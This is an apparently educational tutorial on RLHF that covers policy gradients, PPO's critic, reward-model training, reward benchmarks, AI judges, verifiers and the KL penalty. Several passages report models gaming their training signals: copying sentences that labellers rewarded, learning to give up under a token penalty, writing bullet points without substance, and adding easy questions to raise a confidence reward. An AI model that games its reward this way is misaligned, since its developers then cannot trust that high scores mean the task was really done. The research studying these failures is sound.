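# Fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback: PPO, its critic, and group-based alternatives

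## Background: how a language model learns from scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for its own answers. People compare answers, a second network learns from their choices to score any answer, and an optimisation algorithm then changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which was built to continue text, into a model that follows instructions. It used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which relies on an extra network, the critic, to evaluate partly written answers. Many newer methods drop the critic and compare several answers to the same prompt instead.

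### The model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To produce an answer, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

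$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of the whole response is their product, 0.18.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a language model is already a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Training can therefore start from a model that writes fluent text and adjust its probabilities.

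Before reinforcement learning, the model has usually been trained in two other ways. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives high probability to the actual next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to a much smaller set of good answers, often written by people. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes both as fitting a fixed external dataset, and reinforcement learning as learning from the model's own outputs.

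Imitation has limits that motivate the extra stage. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, noted that next-token training does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce weak demonstrations along with strong ones. When generating, the model must continue its own text, including its mistakes, which it never did during this training. Microsoft AI (2026), reporting on its model MAI-Thinking-1, writes that the early stages make the model broadly competent at prediction but leave open how it should behave, how it should solve long tasks and how much computation it should use on an answer.

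Reinforcement learning fills that gap with a loop. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and each response receives a score. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, a network fitted to human comparisons. The optimiser then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the updated policy samples the next batch. A run may repeat the loop for thousands of batches or many more. The loop needs at least two networks, the policy and the reward model, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most RLHF set-ups add a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, to measure how far training has moved the policy.

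### Learning from comparisons, 2017 to 2020

The approach took its modern form on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks, such as a backflip, that a person can recognise when done well but cannot easily write down as a formula. They showed contractors two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned a reward function from the answers, and at the same time an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise that reward.

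The learned reward made this practical. A contractor took three to five seconds on average to give an answer, and the agents needed far more experience than people could judge at that rate. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and used the reward network to score the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as the backflip.

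Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to text. Starting with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they had labellers pick the best of four continuations, fitted a reward model to the picks, and trained the policy with PPO. For stylistic tasks, this worked with very little data. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

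Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 comparisons, the models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries, though not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The models had learned what labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, and some labellers seem to have used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate.

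Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and worked much more closely with the labellers. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and compared the labellers' judgements with their own. They gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Some of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for these models by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model still beat the references about 65% of the time.

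### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made RLHF a standard part of building a language model. It extended RLHF from summarization to whatever requests customers typed. The work started from GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), used a team of about 40 contractors, and followed three steps that became the template for later work.

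1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and GPT-3 trained on them. The training set held 12,725 prompts, most of them written by the contractors too.
2. *Reward modelling.* For each of 33,207 training prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict which response of a pair the contractor had preferred.
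3. *Reinforcement learning.* The policy answered 31,144 further prompts from customers, with no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer and PPO updated the policy, with a penalty for drifting away from the model of step 1.

Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time over GPT-3 without the examples and 71% of the time over GPT-3 with them.

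Those figures mix the effect of demonstrations with the effect of reinforcement learning. The comparison with the 175-billion-parameter model whose training stopped after step 1 is a better measure of what steps 2 and 3 added, and InstructGPT won it about 73% of the time. The test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which could favour InstructGPT, but the ranking barely changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. These results only measure preference on one company's customer prompts, and people can prefer a small model that follows instructions to a large one that doesn't, even if the small model knows less.

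InstructGPT also improved on some other measures, but unevenly. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, it made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no advantage without that request. It had learned to follow even harmful instructions, and was far more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity.

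After PPO, scores on several standard language benchmarks fell below those of the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". To counter it, they mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO updates, a variant they named PPO-ptx and used for the released results. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
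|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovers most of the loss here, but not always. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.53 for GPT-3 to 13.08 after PPO, and the mix raised it only to 15.23. The supervised model had already fallen to 15.79, so reinforcement learning did not cause most of the drop.

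Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

### The policy gradient

The simplest way to use a score for a whole answer to adjust a model's billions of weights is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams developed long before today's language models. PPO and the group-based methods build on it.

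The aim is to maximise the expected score. For one prompt $x$, with $R(x,y)$ as the score of response $y$, that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list. What training needs is the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to move the weights so that $J$ rises fastest. The score of a given response does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

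$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, which rearranges to $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this puts the probability back in front, and the sum becomes an average over responses that the policy itself samples:

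$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

We can now estimate the full sum from a sample. We draw some responses from the policy, score them, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. We use the logarithm because differentiating it divides by the response's probability. A response that the policy writes ten times as often as another appears in ten times as many updates, and the division cancels the effect of that difference.

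The formula is convenient for text for two reasons. First, a response's probability is a product over tokens, so its log-probability is a sum, and the gradient splits into one term per token that ordinary training software can compute. Second, the formula does not require differentiating $R$, so the score can come from a neural network, a person, or a program that runs the generated code and checks the output.

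#### Subtracting a baseline

This method is very noisy. If all the scores are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad, and the better ones gain on the others only because their push is somewhat larger. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected score, and use $R - b$ as the multiplier. A response then gains probability only if it scored better than expected.

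It may look as if this changes the goal. It doesn't, provided that $b$ does not depend on which response the policy drew. The term that the baseline adds to the gradient has an expected value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

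The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one whatever the model's weights are, so subtracting the same baseline from every response's score does not change the average update. The same is true for each token, with a baseline that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. Lambert mentions batch averages and moving averages as the simplest baselines.

An example with two possible responses shows how much noise there is to remove. Suppose the policy gives response A with probability 0.2 and response B with probability 0.8, and that A scores 5 and B scores 4. Let one weight $\theta$ control the choice, with $\pi(A) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so that a larger $\theta$ makes A more likely. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for A and $-0.2$ for B. The baseline is the expected score, $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 4 = 4.2$.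 The last two columns give the new probability of A after one update with a step size of 1.

| Sampled response | Chance | Update without baseline | Update with baseline | New $\pi(A)$ without | New $\pi(A)$ with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5 × 0.8 = 4.00 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.8 | 4 × (−0.2) = −0.80 | (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The average update is 0.16 both without the baseline ($0.2 \times 4.00 - 0.8 \times 0.80$) and with it ($0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.04$), but the baseline reduces the standard deviation from 1.92 to 0.24. Without the baseline, four updates in five move the policy the wrong way, and the first of these halves the probability of the better answer. Reducing the standard error of the average to the size of the gradient takes 144 samples without the baseline and three with it.

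A baseline is especially important in RLHF because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. A reward model fitted to comparisons learns only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change its predictions of human choices. Plain REINFORCE would have the same expected gradient with those inflated scores, but far more noise. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. This removes the overall offset, but some prompts still attract higher scores than others whatever the policy writes. Correcting for that requires a baseline that depends on the prompt.

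### One score for a whole response

A second source of noise remains even with a baseline for each prompt, because the reward usually arrives only once, at the end of the response. Stiennon and colleagues scored complete summaries and gave no reward at intermediate steps, and Ouyang and colleagues also treated each prompt and response as one episode with one score. In plain REINFORCE, every token of the response then gets the same multiplier. If a 400-token answer is sound except for one false sentence, the update treats the tokens of that sentence exactly like the rest. Answers without the false sentence score higher, so this noise averages out over enough samples, but that can take a large number of them.

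The actor-critic family of methods, to which PPO belongs, attacks this by estimating a separate baseline at every token. The *actor* is the policy itself, the language model that picks the tokens. The *critic*, also called the value model, is a learned network that predicts the final reward from a partly written response. The *advantage* is how much better a token or response did than the baseline predicted, and it takes the place of the raw score in the gradient:

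$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

In its simplest form $A_t$ is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before token $t$. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem ends with a reward of 0.9. The critic had predicted 0.4 up to the point where the model picked a useful substitution, and 0.85 right after. The token that settled on the substitution gets an advantage of 0.5 and the next one only 0.05, so most of the credit goes to the token that changed the outlook. (It also goes to earlier tokens, which the critic rated just as low; generalized advantage estimation, the usual refinement in PPO, can reduce that spill.)

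The critic is another large network to hold in memory and train, and when it predicts badly, the advantages are bad too. Group-based methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) do without a critic by sampling several responses to one prompt and computing the baseline from the responses' scores. These methods go back to using one advantage for the whole response.

### Reinforcement learning in late 2026

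Human preferences are now one of several sources of scores. In the December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) lists three methods that turn a pretrained model into a useful one: supervised fine-tuning, preference training including RLHF, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the response, for example against a known answer or with unit tests. Developers combine the methods in various orders. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, built its R1 model of January 2025 by alternating two rounds of supervised training with two of reinforcement learning. For several 2026 models, developers trained specialist models for separate domains, then merged their skills into one model.

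The loop and the gradient are the same in each case, but the amount of this training that developers do has changed greatly. Lambert compared the two stages for three models with downloadable weights, using their developers' figures for hours of graphics processor (GPU) use.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
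| Beam, by Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, by Thinking Machines Lab (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

The reinforcement learning figure for Beam fits what Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* when the model was released: four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 processors, and more than 100 million rollouts. The Inkling ratio is less certain, because Thinking Machines Lab did not say how many processors it used for pretraining and Lambert had to estimate the number. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, since much of its time goes into generating responses, which uses the hardware less fully.

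Only outside estimates are available for the largest closed laboratories. Lambert reproduces one from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections and the exact shares deserve little weight, but the shift toward post-training is consistent with the open models.

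A policy trained with more computation still learns what its score rewards. Reflection wanted Beam to solve tasks in few tokens, so it subtracted a penalty for unnecessary ones. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained this way naively "will just learn to not solve the task". To use invented numbers, if an attempt takes 60,000 tokens, succeeds one time in twenty for a reward of 1, and loses 0.01 per thousand tokens, its average reward is $0.05 - 0.60 = -0.55$. Giving up at once gets a reward of roughly zero, so the policy gradient will raise the probability of giving up. Antonoglou's solution was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, enough for the model to become both good at the tasks and brief.

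## Collecting comparisons and training a reward model

### Why people compare answers instead of grading them

People asked to grade answers on a fixed scale use the scale very differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators graded the same outputs from eight systems, and their average grades were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.014. A model fitted to those grades would mostly reflect differences between the annotators.

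Comparisons avoid this problem, because a harsh grader and a generous one can still agree that answer A is better than answer B. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested comparisons and ratings on aesthetic judgements. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. Raters also differed in how often they used the extreme scores, 1 and 5, with some giving them to 10% of items and others to 81%.

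That gain is fairly modest, and it doesn't appear everywhere. The three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional conversations, agreed 74.6% of the time on a yes-or-no label but only 57.6% of the time on which of two responses was better. Comparing responses removes differences in how people use a scale, but people who want different things will still disagree.

### Collecting the comparisons

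Labellers usually mark their choice between two responses on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually record only which response the labeller preferred, not how strongly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an open dataset from Nvidia, labellers chose among seven options and also wrote a justification. To limit the effect of outliers, Nvidia kept the three most similar judgements for each task, averaged them and rounded the result.

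The model that wrote the responses also matters, because models write differently and a reward model is more reliable on the kind of text it has seen. Developers therefore try to collect comparisons of answers from the current policy or a similar model. The data becomes less useful as the policy changes, and it is expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. A small contract of about $500,000 might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, with much of the early data wasted while the buyer and the vendor work out the instructions.

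The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. More recent figures for open-ended conversation are no better. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels. All three agreed 39% of the time (random guessing would give 6%), and all three differed 8% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators were unanimous on about a quarter of the items, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33, which corrects for chance in the same way as alpha.

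Precise criteria can raise agreement a good deal. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a protocol with four fixed points of comparison and labelled 70 of 100 items identically, for a kappa of 0.71, though their task was also less subjective. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which better instructions can fix, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience, but averaging the labels removes both kinds.

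### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss to minimise is

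$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the network scores one answer 1.2 and another 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. If the labeller chose the first, the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the labeller chose the second, the gap counts as −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. The last column below is the size of the loss's slope, which determines how strongly the update changes the two scores.

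| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 | 0.69 |

Choices to which the model gave a low probability therefore change its weights most. The model can also be trained on labels that disagree. If 69 of 100 labellers prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when that answer scores 0.8 higher than the second. A wider gap would raise the loss on the 31 dissenting labels by more than it would lower it on the other 69. But the scores don't record why labellers disagree. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, a short answer and a long one get the same score, as they would if no labeller cared about length.

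### Turning a language model into a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Developers take a pretrained or fine-tuned model and replace the layer that assigns probabilities to the next token with a small linear layer that outputs one number. The new layer computes this number from the network's internal state at the final token, after the network has processed the whole prompt and response. During training, the network scores both responses in a pair, and the optimizer updates all of the network's weights to reduce the loss.

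When nine responses to a prompt are ranked, each appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled these overlapping pairs into one dataset for InstructGPT, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the team put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch. The usual advice is still to train for only one pass over the data, but in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that eight of their eighteen best reward models had trained for two.

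The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. It can even differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 3.1 for a poem and 1.4 for tax advice doesn't mean the poem is better. The size of a gap does matter, since doubling all the scores in the example would raise the predicted probability from 69% to 83%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends ignoring the raw score and instead checking accuracy on pairs held out of training, calibration (whether people make the choices predicted at 69% about 69% of the time), and the behaviour of a policy trained on the scores.

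Disagreement between labellers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If two labellers agree 73% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual's choice only 73% to 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in toss-ups or spread evenly over all pairs. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

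### Benchmarks for reward models

RewardBench 2 avoids the problem of taste by using answers that can be checked as right or wrong. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The scores below are for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model Malik and colleagues tested, which averaged 84.1.

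| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | the answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | the answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | the right decision to comply or refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | the answer that stays on topic | 98.4 |
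| Ties | 102 | any correct answer over any wrong one, with no strong favourite among the correct ones | 81.2 |

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts final performance depends on how developers use the reward model. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers to choose from, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and results on other tasks.

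With PPO, the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the trained policy's performance was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. The policy started at an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark brought it to roughly 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on different prompts, did worse. Malik and colleagues advise applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own policy model instead of downloading that reward model.

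Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and also found little connection between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of human judgement, so the exact figures may not carry over, but their explanation is convincing. Suppose the policy's average score is 2, so that only answers scoring above 2 gain probability. If the reward model gives a bad answer 0.5 and a mediocre one 0.3, the ranking is wrong, but both answers will still become rarer. If it gives the bad answer 3, the policy will learn to write it. Accuracy counts these as the same mistake. Leaving out the harmless mistakes usually made accuracy a better predictor of the policy's improvement, but not a reliable one.

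A reward model can also be right for the wrong reason. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 on a two-answer version of RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B scored 88.5. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Among their correct verdicts, 20% of Qwen3-14B's and 37% of RRM-32B's rested on unsound reasons, such as choosing a comforting reply because it had bullet points. A policy can learn to produce bullet points without the comfort. (Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged the match, so the percentages depend on its opinion.)

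*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and RLHF results among top models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match both best-of-N and PPO results much better than other benchmarks' scores do. For now, benchmarks seem good enough for ruling out bad reward models but not for choosing among decent ones.

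### Rewards from AI judges, rubrics and verifiers

A language model can do the labelling instead of people, for less than a cent per comparison. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model is given a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that follows the principle better. A reward model then trains on those picks as usual. Labelling by a model works well for general chat and large volumes of easy cases. Lambert reports that mixed pipelines, which send the difficult comparisons to people, do better on broader tests.

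His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Bias is worse for training, since more data won't average it out. For example, models favour their own writing, and a judge may change its verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. The noise in AI labels isn't negligible either. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of safety examples. AI judges also match human verdicts less often on contested cases, where they are needed most. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, an AI judge making yes-or-no decisions matched the human verdict 93% of the time when all five people agreed, and 76% of the time when only two did.

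An AI judge can also score the policy's answers directly during training. Comparing every pair in a group of 32 answers takes 496 judgements, while scoring each answer alone takes 32. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, notes that comparing only some of the pairs makes an answer's reward depend on which others it is compared with, so it trains on separate scores instead.

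Rubrics make such scoring more specific. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, usually written by a language model, and a judge model checks the answer against each item. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric's hard rules include listing exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include clear and engaging writing. Rubrics suit tasks with no single right answer but some checkable parts, such as scientific explanations and factual reports. They fail when the list is incomplete, because an answer can meet every criterion and still contain a false date.

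A verifier is inexpensive and needs no judge whose preferences a model could exploit, but it only suits tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, programming and instructions with mechanical rules. Shang and colleagues list several ways it can fail. Mathematics checkers usually ignore the steps, so a lucky guess earns full reward. They can also misread a correct answer, and unit tests never cover every case. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that measured accuracy fell sharply in one run, partly because the model had stopped putting its final answer in the required box, which the checker scored as zero.

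Designers of rubrics and verifiers must also decide whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a model on prompts with two constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success led it to learn both. When the two were about equally hard, either scheme worked. All-or-nothing rewards require that the model sometimes succeeds at the start of training.

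Some researchers have used the model's own confidence as the reward when no solutions are available. Ghimire and colleagues trained models with three versions of this reward for about six passes over a set of math problems. Accuracy rose sharply during the first pass and later fell, as the models learned to repeat themselves or to add unrelated questions that they could answer confidently. The reward had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a developer without the solutions would not have noticed the decline.

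### Signs of a poor reward model

Several faults in a reward model can be detected before training a policy. The most common is scoring longer answers too highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may favour longer answers because they look more helpful, and confident ones even when they are wrong. Overall accuracy can hide a length bias. If labellers prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, a reward model that is right on 91% of those pairs and only 55% of the others is still right on 80% overall. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups exposes the problem. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose during training largely because responses got longer, while response length stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

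Low agreement between the reward model and human raters on new answers is another warning sign. Held-out pairs are an easy test because they come from the same models as the training pairs. A better test is to sample new answers from the policy that is about to be trained, have people compare a few hundred pairs, and see how far the reward model's accuracy drops. The scores themselves are also worth checking, because the policy has little to learn from a prompt if most answers to it score about the same. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) shows a reward model giving nearly equal or even reversed scores to answers with opposite meanings.

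The hardest fault to catch is that the reward model's score can stop matching human preferences as the policy changes. Best-of-N sampling takes little compute and can reveal this before training. Picking the highest-scoring answer out of 4, then 16, then 64 shifts the selection toward high-scoring answers, much as training would. People then compare the selected answers with ordinary ones. If the score keeps climbing but people stop preferring the selected answers, a policy trained on that score will probably have the same problem. When developers retrain the reward model on newer answers, its zero point may also move. They can score a fixed set of old answers with both versions to see how much of a change in score comes from the reward model and how much from the policy.

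## Setting the objective: reward minus a penalty for drifting

Because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, RLHF does not maximise the score alone. It subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

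The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for drifting. If a response is ten times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, the penalty lowers its score by $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

The penalty splits into one term per token, as the log-probability of a response does. Implementations usually subtract each term from its token's reward and add the reward model's score at the last token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, and the reward model gives the response a score of 1.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards for the three tokens are −0.07, +0.02 and 1.2. The second token's reward is positive because the policy gives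 that token a lower probability than the reference model does.

### The best possible policy

This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, multiply each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

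To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Here is the solution for a prompt with three possible responses.

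| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference model to 1.35 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.76 with $\beta = 0.5$, while the KL divergence rises from zero to 0.32 and then 0.92. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 adds less reward than moving from the reference model to $\beta = 1$, and it causes more drift.

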